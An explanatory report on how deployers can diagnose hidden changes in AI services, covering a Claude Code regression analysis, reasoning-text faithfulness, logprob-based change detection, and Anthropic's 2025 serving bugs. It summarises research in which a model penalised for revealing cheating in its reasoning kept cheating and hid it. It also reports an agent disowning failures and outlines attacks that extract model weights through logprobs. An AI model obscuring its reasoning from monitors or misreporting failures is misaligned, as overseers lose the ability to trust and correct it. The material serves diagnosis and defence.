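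Press coverage credited this analysis to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links her to the GitHub account that filed the complaint, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the findings hers. However, the sessions appear to have been someone else's. The same figures are in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), by benvanik, an engineer whom the text calls Ben and who describes the data as his own. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analysed the logs and wrote the report. The analysis therefore seems to cover one engineer's experience, although it looked like a survey of heavy users.

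The clearest change was that the agent read less before it edited. It made 6.6 file reads per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7% between these periods. The engineer interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the second. All of these figures can be calculated from an ordinary agent trace.

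Measuring the length of the reasoning was harder, because its text disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March. The signatures remained, and they contain an encrypted copy of the text that grows with its length. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The analysis could therefore estimate the length of the reasoning from its signature. For example, a signature of 1,560 characters corresponded to about 589 characters of reasoning. The estimated median length of a block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 600 after 12 March.

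The method seems good enough to track relative changes, but the absolute lengths are doubtful. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 returned summaries of its reasoning by default. If the visible text was a summary, the analysis estimated how long a summary would have been, and the reasoning itself may have been much longer.

The report tied the decline in quality to the hiding of the text, because a separate complaint about quality dated from 8 March, when more than half of the blocks first came back empty. But that explanation doesn't fit the report's own estimates, which put the large drop in median length in February, before most of the text was hidden. The median was about 560 characters from 1 to 5 March, when nearly all of the text was still visible, and about 600 after all of it was hidden.

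Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the text changed only the display, not the reasoning or its budget, and saved time because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries. He named two changes of defaults that could have shortened the reasoning. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced *adaptive thinking* with Opus 4.6, which varies the amount of reasoning by request instead of using a fixed budget. On 3 March it had lowered the default *effort*, a setting for how much work the model puts into a response, from high to medium. Users could reverse both changes in their settings. Cherny also suggested that the missing text had misled the Claude model that did the analysis. This may explain why the model identified the hiding as the cause, but it doesn't undermine the signature estimates or the read counts, which don't depend on the text.

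Anthropic published its postmortem on 23 April and named three causes. One was the lower default effort, which it dated to 4 March and had since reversed. Another was a bug introduced on 26 March by a change meant to save users money. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. As the agent kept working, it had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, which explains the forgetfulness and repetition users described. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the server could no longer reuse stored work.

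The last cause was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing a problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

| Date in 2026 | Change by Anthropic | File reads per edit in the engineer's logs |
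|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 that week, 2.8 the next |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort goes from high to medium | 2.5 that week |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text disappears from the logs | 2.5, then 2.2 |
| 26 March | The bug starts deleting earlier reasoning | 2.0 that week, 1.6 the next |
| 16 April | The prompt limits the length of answers | The logs end on 1 April |

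The postmortem therefore only partly explains the engineer's figures. The first of its three causes came more than two weeks after reads per edit had fallen to 2.8, and the word limits came two weeks after the logs ended. Adaptive thinking fits the February fall best, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause, and it may not have been one. Reads per edit had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 in the week before adaptive thinking arrived, so the ratio probably depends heavily on the work being done.

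The engineer's work did change, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Some of the report's other figures are weak too. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early or disown a failure fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the engineer had added its phrases in response to specific incidents, so it was bound to match the period of those incidents. The report's breakdowns of the 173 add up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

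### How far the logs got

The logs showed the failure as a lasting change in the agent's behaviour, during weeks when Anthropic's tests had not reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and Anthropic later credited the people who sent in specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

The analysis correctly placed the fault in Anthropic's product and was plausibly right about shorter reasoning, but it located the fault only roughly because it could not separate several overlapping changes. It also concluded from differences between hours of the day that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, although one of those hours had only 13 blocks. Anthropic says that its serving systems were unaffected, unlike in the September 2025 incident.

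The engineer could have measured how much the new default mattered by running the same tasks many times at medium and at high effort, with everything else unchanged. One user who replied to Cherny had raised the setting to its maximum and reported no terrible session since, which is encouraging but is only one person's impression.

Claude Code also runs on the customer's own machine, so a customer can record what it sends. The engineer had set up a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the API, to confirm that no reasoning text was coming back. A record of the outgoing requests would presumably have contained evidence of two of the three causes: the instruction to discard old reasoning, repeated turn after turn, and later the new word limits.

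An outsider who saw the instruction to discard reasoning could not have recognised it as evidence of a bug, because they would not have known that Anthropic designed it to apply only once. Even Anthropic, which knew the design, needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug. Two unrelated experiments had obscured it. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the relevant source code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

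Users could restore the old effort setting themselves, but only Anthropic could fix the bug and correct the prompt. Anthropic reported that all three problems were resolved by 20 April but gave no figures for the agent's behaviour afterwards. The engineer could have produced those figures by running the same analysis on sessions from May. Customers can also check whether a provider has made the repair it announced. InfoQ describes a user who found the word limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic had said it had removed them.

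All three faults were in Anthropic's harness, and the API behind it worked normally, so they would not have affected an insurer that calls the API from its own harness. A deployer that builds on a provider's ready-made agent is exposed to faults in the provider's harness as well as in the model, and can rule out fewer parts on its own.

### Whether the text shows why the model acted

The engineer might have drawn the wrong conclusion even with the full reasoning text. Reasoning text is *faithful* if it includes the factors that determined the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a factor. In 2025 Anthropic put hints into questions, checked that the models had used them, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned them. The reasoning mentioned the hints 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, according to a passage of the study quoted in the replies to bcherny.

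Both models are now old, and current ones may do better or worse. But the result suggests that the insurer should read the reasoning for several rejected claims rather than just one. Suppose that handwriting makes the assistant more likely to reject a claim, and that handwriting appears in its reasoning a quarter of the time. An engineer who reads the reasoning for one rejected claim will probably find no mention of it. With ten claims, the chance of at least one mention is about 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰), provided that the mentions are independent. They may not be, since a model could leave out one kind of factor every time.

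Training can also make the written reasoning less informative without the deployer knowing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop mentioning the cheating but went on doing it. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated how much it had improved. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

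The same reasoning may be decent evidence from one model and poor evidence from another, depending on whether the provider trained the model in this way. An insurer can't tell that from the reasoning and would have to learn it from the provider, as outside-the-box information.

Developers still find the text useful. Of those who answered Cherny, one uses it to work out what went wrong before trying again, and another often learns from it that the prompt left out an instruction. A third has seen Claude write confused reasoning and then take the right action anyway. The text is good for finding misunderstandings, which someone can then check against the prompt or the documents, but it is much less reliable as proof of what caused a decision.

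If the model's reasoning mentions handwriting, the insurer therefore has a reason to run the test with typed receipts. A missing mention does not justify skipping the test, especially when the insurer sees only a summary, because the summarising model may have left out a remark that was in the original.

### Why providers withhold it

Providers hide the text mainly to prevent *distillation*, the training of one model on the output of another. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it contains worked steps as well as answers. A rival that collected enough of it could copy some of the model's ability without paying for the research behind the model.

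OpenAI gives this reason in its documentation. Its API removes earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation, and OpenAI calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says only that summaries prevent misuse on its page about thinking, but in 2026 it published a separate statement on what it calls distillation attacks. Since September 2026 it has again charged for `reasoning_extraction` refusals, saying that it measures few false positives among them.

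One person who replied to Cherny asked why a company would worry about rivals copying text that doesn't represent the model's real reasoning. Another answered that writing the text improves a model's performance whether or not it is representative. That seems right, because a worked solution can be good training material even if the model reached its answer by another route. Unfaithfulness is therefore a poor reason to withhold the text from customers, who can treat it as uncertain evidence.

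Speed is another reason for hiding the reasoning, and Cherny also pointed out that most people don't look at it. This supports hiding it by default, but not refusing it to a customer who asks and is willing to wait. A better argument for withholding it follows from OpenAI's experiment with penalties. If every customer could read the raw reasoning, a provider would be tempted to train the model to make it presentable, and the text might then reveal less to everyone, including the provider's own safety staff.

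These arguments are stronger against giving everyone the full text than against smaller disclosures, several of which benvanik requested in the report. One was a count of reasoning tokens with each response. OpenAI provides this count, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* now describes a field, `thinking_tokens`, that counts the raw reasoning rather than the summary. In Anthropic's example, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are reasoning. According to *What instrumentation is missing*, a GitHub issue, one of Anthropic's software kits added support for the field on 28 May 2026, after the complaints. With this count in the logs, nobody would have needed to estimate reasoning length from signatures, and a rival learns almost nothing from it.

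Anthropic notes that reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows longer, and that the model may skip reasoning on simple tasks. The insurer should therefore compare counts from similar claims at similar steps. Otherwise, it could mistake a run of easy claims for a change at the provider.

Settings are just as harmless to disclose, and they can directly show the cause of a problem. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. An insurer that moved to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort could lower it by accident and blame the new model's training for the result. However, a returned setting can be out of date. OpenAI lets a deployer change the effort partway through a conversation, but the response still shows the value from the original request.

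A provider could show the full reasoning only to customers it has verified. Both companies already do something similar. OpenAI may require verification before it returns summaries, and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations. A verified insurer could receive the full reasoning for a limited number of documented failures. A verified customer can still leak the text, but the provider could limit how much it shares and cut off access.

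The signatures could allow an even narrower arrangement. They give the insurer an encrypted copy of the reasoning behind its wrong rejections, which the provider can decrypt. The insurer could send back 200 signatures and ask how many of the texts refer to handwriting, and the provider could reply with just the number. Anthropic's page on thinking does not describe such a service. The provider would have to process reasoning full of customers' personal details, and the insurer would have to trust the provider to report accurately on evidence that might show the provider was at fault.

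## Log-probabilities and repeated queries

The insurer can also measure how strongly the model favoured a wrong answer. Some providers return a logprob with each token, and with any provider the insurer can send the same claim many times and count how often each answer appears. Both measurements also help to detect unannounced changes by the provider.

### Near-ties and confident errors

Suppose the assistant fills in a short form that ends in `pay` or `deny`, and that it has wrongly rejected two valid claims. With invented figures, the logprobs at the last token might be:

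| Token | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | −0.65 (52%) | −0.01 (99%) |
| `pay` | −0.78 (46%) | −5.30 (0.5%) |

The model was almost equally likely to approve or deny Claim A. It denied the claim by chance and might well have approved it on a second attempt. Claim B was a confident error, and the model would deny it again 99 times in 100 if it were resent.

For claim A, the engineers can make the instructions clearer or pass such cases to staff, and they should suspect anything that could tip a close decision, such as a raised temperature. For claim B, they should first read the documents the assistant retrieved, because a logprob measures how strongly the model favours an answer given the text it received, and that text may be wrong. If the assistant retrieved an expired policy, a denial is the right answer to that text, and a good model should give it a high probability. A bad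 association from training could produce the same high probability.

Engineers also have to read the logprob of the token that states the decision. Most of the form is brackets and field names, which the model predicts almost perfectly. If forty such tokens have a logprob of −0.01 each and the decision has −0.65, the average is about −0.026, which looks like near-certainty. If several tokens mean the same thing, such as `deny` and `reject`, the engineers need to add up their probabilities.

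Logprobs are especially useful in experiments. Suppose a handwritten receipt raises the chance that a claim is denied from 2% to 15%. Engineers who can only count answers need about 70 repeats of each version of the claim for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With logprobs, a few requests for each version are enough, because every response includes the probability.

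Counting answers across repeated queries works with every provider, however, and it captures the effect of every step before the answer. This matters for models that reason first, because the reasoning has usually settled the decision before the model writes the final token. Suppose half of a model's possible lines of reasoning end in a denial, and every line of reasoning makes its own conclusion 99% likely. About 50 of 100 repeats would then be denials, but the logprob would be close to zero every time because it measures only how likely the answer is given the reasoning before it.

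Counts depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the narrow lead for denial in claim A becomes about 77 denials in 100. An engineer who counts at a low temperature will therefore overestimate the model's confidence at the normal temperature.

### How well these figures predict mistakes

A confidence figure helps only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers often measure this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

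Two well-known results come from older models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely before the training that turned the model into an assistant, and less closely afterwards. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked models the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated a wide spread of meanings as a warning of hallucination. Their method had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that counted different wordings as different answers.

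An AUC of 0.79 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but too low to decide which to trust. The method is designed to catch answers that a model makes up afresh each time, so it misses consistent mistakes such as the wrongful rejection of Claim B. If the model has learned to count handwriting against a claim, all fifty repeats may produce the same wrong rejection.

The insurer's staff have reviewed real claims, so it doesn't have to rely on results for other models. It can group these claims by the probability the model gave to its chosen decision and count the errors in each group. If 40% of denials with a probability below 60% turned out to be wrong, but only 3% of those above 95%, the probability would help the insurer choose which denials staff should see. The insurer would need to repeat the count whenever the model changes.

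### Detecting a change from logprobs

Logprobs for the same request vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the rounding differences that can change an answer at temperature zero also affect logprobs. An engineer who sends the same request every day therefore can't assume that a difference in logprobs means the provider has changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages over two weeks in August 2025. The paper's test checks whether the averages have moved by more than these fluctuations would explain.

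1. Send "x" N times in each of two periods. Each time, ask for one token of output and the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
2. If a token appears in some of the returned lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the N requests in each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is S.
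5. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times.
6. Count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real one. That share is the *p-value*.

In symbols, with n tokens and with āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ as the averages for token i in the two periods:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here is an example with invented averages for three tokens:

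| Token | First period | Second period | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −1.80 | −1.62 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −4.00 | −3.91 | 0.09 |

The differences add up to 0.33, so S = 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. S means little on its own. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.11, the p-value is 0.003 and something has probably changed. If 300 do, the difference is ordinary fluctuation.

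To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. AUC here is the chance that a comparison with an altered copy scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
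| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The cost advantage is more certain than the lead in accuracy, because the margins of error of the top two methods overlap. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step.

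An hourly test of this kind needs a strict threshold. With a cut-off of p < 0.01, 8,760 tests a year would give about 88 false alarms for each *endpoint* (one model as served by one host). For their survey of 189 endpoints, the researchers compared each day's responses with the previous day's. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they would not have flagged the 0.11 in the example.

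The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints and 7 of the 10 providers. They occurred at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. The survey found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

None of the four providers that the researchers contacted confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial. At the host Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a cosmetic change in the software that turns tokens into text.

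An alarm from this test shows that something changed, but not what or why. The researchers see this as acceptable because customers should hear about any systematic change. But the insurer has to choose between going back to an old version and waiting for the host to repair a machine, and the alarm doesn't help it decide.

The test may also be too sensitive for the insurer's purpose, since one step of fine-tuning might not change any claim decisions. After an alarm, the engineers should run a saved set of reviewed claims through the model and check whether the decisions have changed. The absence of an alarm can be more informative, because if the averages stayed steady while wrong rejections doubled, new weights are an unlikely cause. A one-letter prompt could still miss a fault that affects only long requests.

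### Detecting a change from the answers alone

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) needs no logprobs. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts in two periods and compares every pair of answers position by position. If the model is the same, answers from different periods should resemble each other as much as answers from the same period do. The test combines three average similarities:

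D = (similarity within period 1) + (similarity within period 2) − 2 × (similarity between the periods)

If the similarities were 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, for example, D would be 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. Random regrouping can again show whether a value that large is unusual. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

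The test works at ordinary temperatures, so a deployer can use it on almost any model. But answers vary so much by chance that small changes are hard to detect, which explains the AUC of 0.670 in the comparison above.

The group behind logprob tracking has since found a way to get more information from output tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely to come next. At a very low temperature, a model chooses between the tied tokens at random, but after a tiny change in their logits it produces one of them almost every time.

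The softmax formula explains why the temperature matters so much. If a change in the model raises one of two tied logits by d, the odds between the two tokens become exp(d / T) to 1. With d = 0.1:

| Temperature | Share of the favoured token | Requests needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | about 6,300 each |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | about 65 each |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | about 10 each |

The last column gives the approximate number of requests needed for an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two tied tokens, the signal-to-noise formula that Chauvin and colleagues derive reduces to d² / 4T² per request, so halving the temperature makes each request four times as informative. If one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature makes each request less informative, because the model outputs that token every time, both before and after a small change.

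To find border inputs, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The rounding that makes a failed claim hard to reproduce also creates many exact ties, which should otherwise be extremely rare. The method then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Later checks send five prompts three times each.

In principle, a token that appears in one period but not the other proves a change. With only three requests, however, there is a one in four chance that two equally likely tokens will give the same answer every time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore measure how much each token's share has changed and average this over the prompts. Their method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best rival method using only output tokens reached 0.61 at the same cost.

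The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78%, although they had mostly picked cheap models. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

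Border inputs are specific to an endpoint, so a deployer that changes host would have to search for new ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the earlier search found 50 through Anthropic's API but none through Amazon's cloud after nearly 15,000 requests. With only three requests per prompt, the method could also miss a fault that affects a small share of traffic, such as one in 2025 that, according to Chauvin and colleagues, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

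### Where the provider fixes the temperature

The border-input method needs a temperature at or near zero, which many current models don't allow. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Claude 4.7 and all later models return an error for any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's Chinese-language page *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, still lists 0 to 1 as the permitted range, so a deployer should test the setting before relying on it.

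A deployer that reaches a model through an intermediary may not even get an error when its temperature setting is ignored. OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, states in its documentation that it ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7. An insurer that requested a temperature of zero through OpenRouter would record 0 in its log, but the model would run at the provider's own setting.

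Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When a model reasons before it answers, the method uses the first word of the reasoning, so it fails if the provider withholds that reasoning. This happened with two of OpenAI's open models hosted by Amazon. The method as designed therefore does not work on the leading Claude models.

Part of the idea still works at a temperature of 1. Suppose a change in the model raises the score for denial by 0.5 relative to the score for payment. The assistant would then reject 62% of the time a claim that it used to reject half the time, and 3.3% of the time one that it used to reject 2% of the time. Detecting the first shift takes about 250 requests before the change and 250 after it, while detecting the second takes about 2,500 each. The insurer could therefore collect claims that the assistant rejects about half the time and resend a few hundred requests each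 week. This costs far more than a one-letter prompt, but it measures decisions that the insurer cares about.

### Who still offers logprobs

In 2025, 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities, with between 5 and 20 alternatives per token. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, many open-weight models and every available model from xAI. By late 2026, most of the leading proprietary models no longer returned log-probabilities.

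| Provider and models | Logprobs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | No |
| Anthropic, Claude | No |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Often |

Developers already could not get logprobs from OpenAI's GPT-5 models when reasoning was on. For the newer models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob and temperature settings unless they set the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support `none`, so developers can use neither setting with them.

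Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get usable logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 without reasoning. All of them returned the logprob of the chosen token, but three failed with a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. The chosen token's logprob would show that claim A was doubtful, but not that the alternative was `pay`. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the logprobs came back empty when the model had to follow a fixed output format. The insurer's assistant would have this problem, because its harness must be able to parse the decision.

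Google introduced logprobs for Gemini in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". Some months later, a user of two Gemini 3 preview models reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error. A developer, J_Kvt, then asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that it was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 will return them. Google's newer Interactions API also lacks logprobs, and LossFunctionary was told in a forum reply that this is intended too (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

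Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but silently ignores the logprob and seed fields. An insurer that switched from OpenAI to Claude by changing the address and model name would get no warning that it had stopped receiving confidence figures.

One deployer used logprobs to score answers drawn from retrieved documents, but had to drop the score when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini, according to the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had been calculating the published figures separately from the real ones to hide some tokens. The thread contains no evidence for this claim, but customers can check for large discrepancies by repeating a query and counting how often a token appears. At a temperature of 1, a token with a reported probability of 52% should appear in about 52 of 100 answers.

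### What logprobs give away

Providers have a security reason to limit logprobs. A model calculates its logits in its last layer, by multiplying a list of h activations by a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W r

Here r is the list of activations, z is the list of logits, and h is the model's *hidden dimension*. The toy claims model has four tokens but only two activations, so its four logits can't vary freely. An observer who knows the pattern can use any two suitable logits to calculate the other two. A real model might have 100,000 tokens and a few thousand activations, so every list of 100,000 logits would lie in a space of only a few thousand dimensions.

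An attacker can exploit this by collecting complete lists of logits for many different prompts. The first h lists are linearly independent and every later one is a linear combination of them, so the attacker can find h by counting the independent lists. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, except for an unknown mixing of its columns, because W and r can change in ways that cancel out and leave the logits the same.

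In 2024 two groups used API access to recover hidden details of commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hidden dimension of about 4,096 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*). The API returned only a few logprobs at a time, but it let customers add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could therefore push different tokens to the top of the list in turn and work out every token's logprob.

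This reveals a trade secret but not enough to copy the model, because all the earlier layers stay hidden. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that researchers have also used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts, and that logprobs would give a rival more information for distillation.

Providers can make extraction slower and more expensive by returning fewer alternatives, adding noise, or refusing requests that combine logprobs with a bias. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the 2024 attacks. Removing logprobs does not fully prevent extraction if the bias setting remains, because Carlini and colleagues also described a slower attack that uses only the bias and the chosen tokens.

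A short list of logprobs without a bias setting would still serve most diagnostic purposes. Five alternatives at the decision token are enough to tell claim A from claim B, and the hourly change test worked on hosts that returned only five. The security argument therefore supports limiting logprobs better than removing them. It is also weaker for customers under contract than for anonymous ones, because a provider can see whether a known customer's requests look like attempted extraction.

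The property that leaks the last layer can also help customers verify which model is answering. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the space of possible logits works like a signature, because different models almost never share one. A customer who knows a model's signature can check whether a new response fits it. The check can also narrow down what changed, because retraining the last layer moves the space, while a new hidden instruction only alters the logits within it. But the customer needs far more logits than any leading provider now returns, so in practice the check is limited mostly to open-weight models, whose signatures the customer can calculate from the published weights.

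## Records that only the provider holds

Repeated queries can show the insurer that something at the provider has changed. But the cause may be in the routing, the chips or the software that runs the model, and then the insurer can't find it in its own logs or in the model's weights. Three faults of this kind overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. Anthropic described them in unusual detail in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), so outsiders can compare what customers saw with what happened on the servers.

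### Three faults in the serving of Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API or Amazon's and Google's clouds.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming million-token *context window* (the most text a model can take in at once). These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests, though the postmortem doesn't explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads its load sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

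The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the exchange usually went there too. If misrouting had affected each request independently, a claim that took nine requests in the worst hour would have had a 79% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.84⁹). With perfectly sticky routing, the error would have affected only 16% of claims, but at every step. An engineer who sent the last step of such a claim again might have got the same failure and concluded that the claim itself was the cause.

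Another fault, introduced on 25 August when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, corrupted the output itself. An optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. A Thai character in the insurer's form would stop the harness from parsing the decision, so someone would notice, but if the same fault ever put `deny` where `pay` belonged, the result would look like an ordinary decision.

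The remaining fault affected how the servers choose among likely tokens. Claude uses *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest before the random draw. In the toy claims model at a temperature of 0.5, the three most probable tokens have a combined probability of 0.999, so a threshold of 0.99 removes `deny_request` from the draw.

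To do this, a server has to rank the tokens. Claude is spread over dozens of chips, which makes an exact ranking slow, so Anthropic used a faster routine called *approximate top-k*. It finds the k most probable tokens but may get the least probable of them wrong. On TPUs, a bug in the compiler (the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made the routine drop the most probable token instead. If the toy model lost `lookup_order`, which it normally picks 87% of the time, it would pass two claims in three to staff and ask the customer a question about the rest. The effect would be worse for a yes-or-no decision, because a model that gave `pay` 97% and `deny` almost all the rest would deny the claim nearly every time it lost `pay`.

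An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so 0.4512 and 0.4508 become the same number. For speed, the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits, where the two numbers differ. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when it fixed the mismatch in precision. Removing it exposed the bug in the ranking routine.

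The resulting failures depended on batch size, on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic warned that the new routine might treat tokens near the threshold slightly differently, so some customers might want to adjust their top-p setting again. The insurer should therefore test for changes in the model's behaviour even after a successful repair.

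### Why the faults lasted for weeks

Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error after 30 days and for the corrupted output after eight. The ranking bug lasted nine or ten days on Haiku 3.5 and more than two weeks on Opus 3.

Anthropic's evaluations ran throughout but missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the finished task may therefore barely detect the fault. Complaints were more sensitive to the faults but hard to interpret, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

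Privacy rules slowed the engineers further. Anthropic limits when its staff can read customers' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that this kept engineers from "the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". For weeks, neither Anthropic, which had the machines, nor its customers, who had the bad answers, could connect the answers to the machines.

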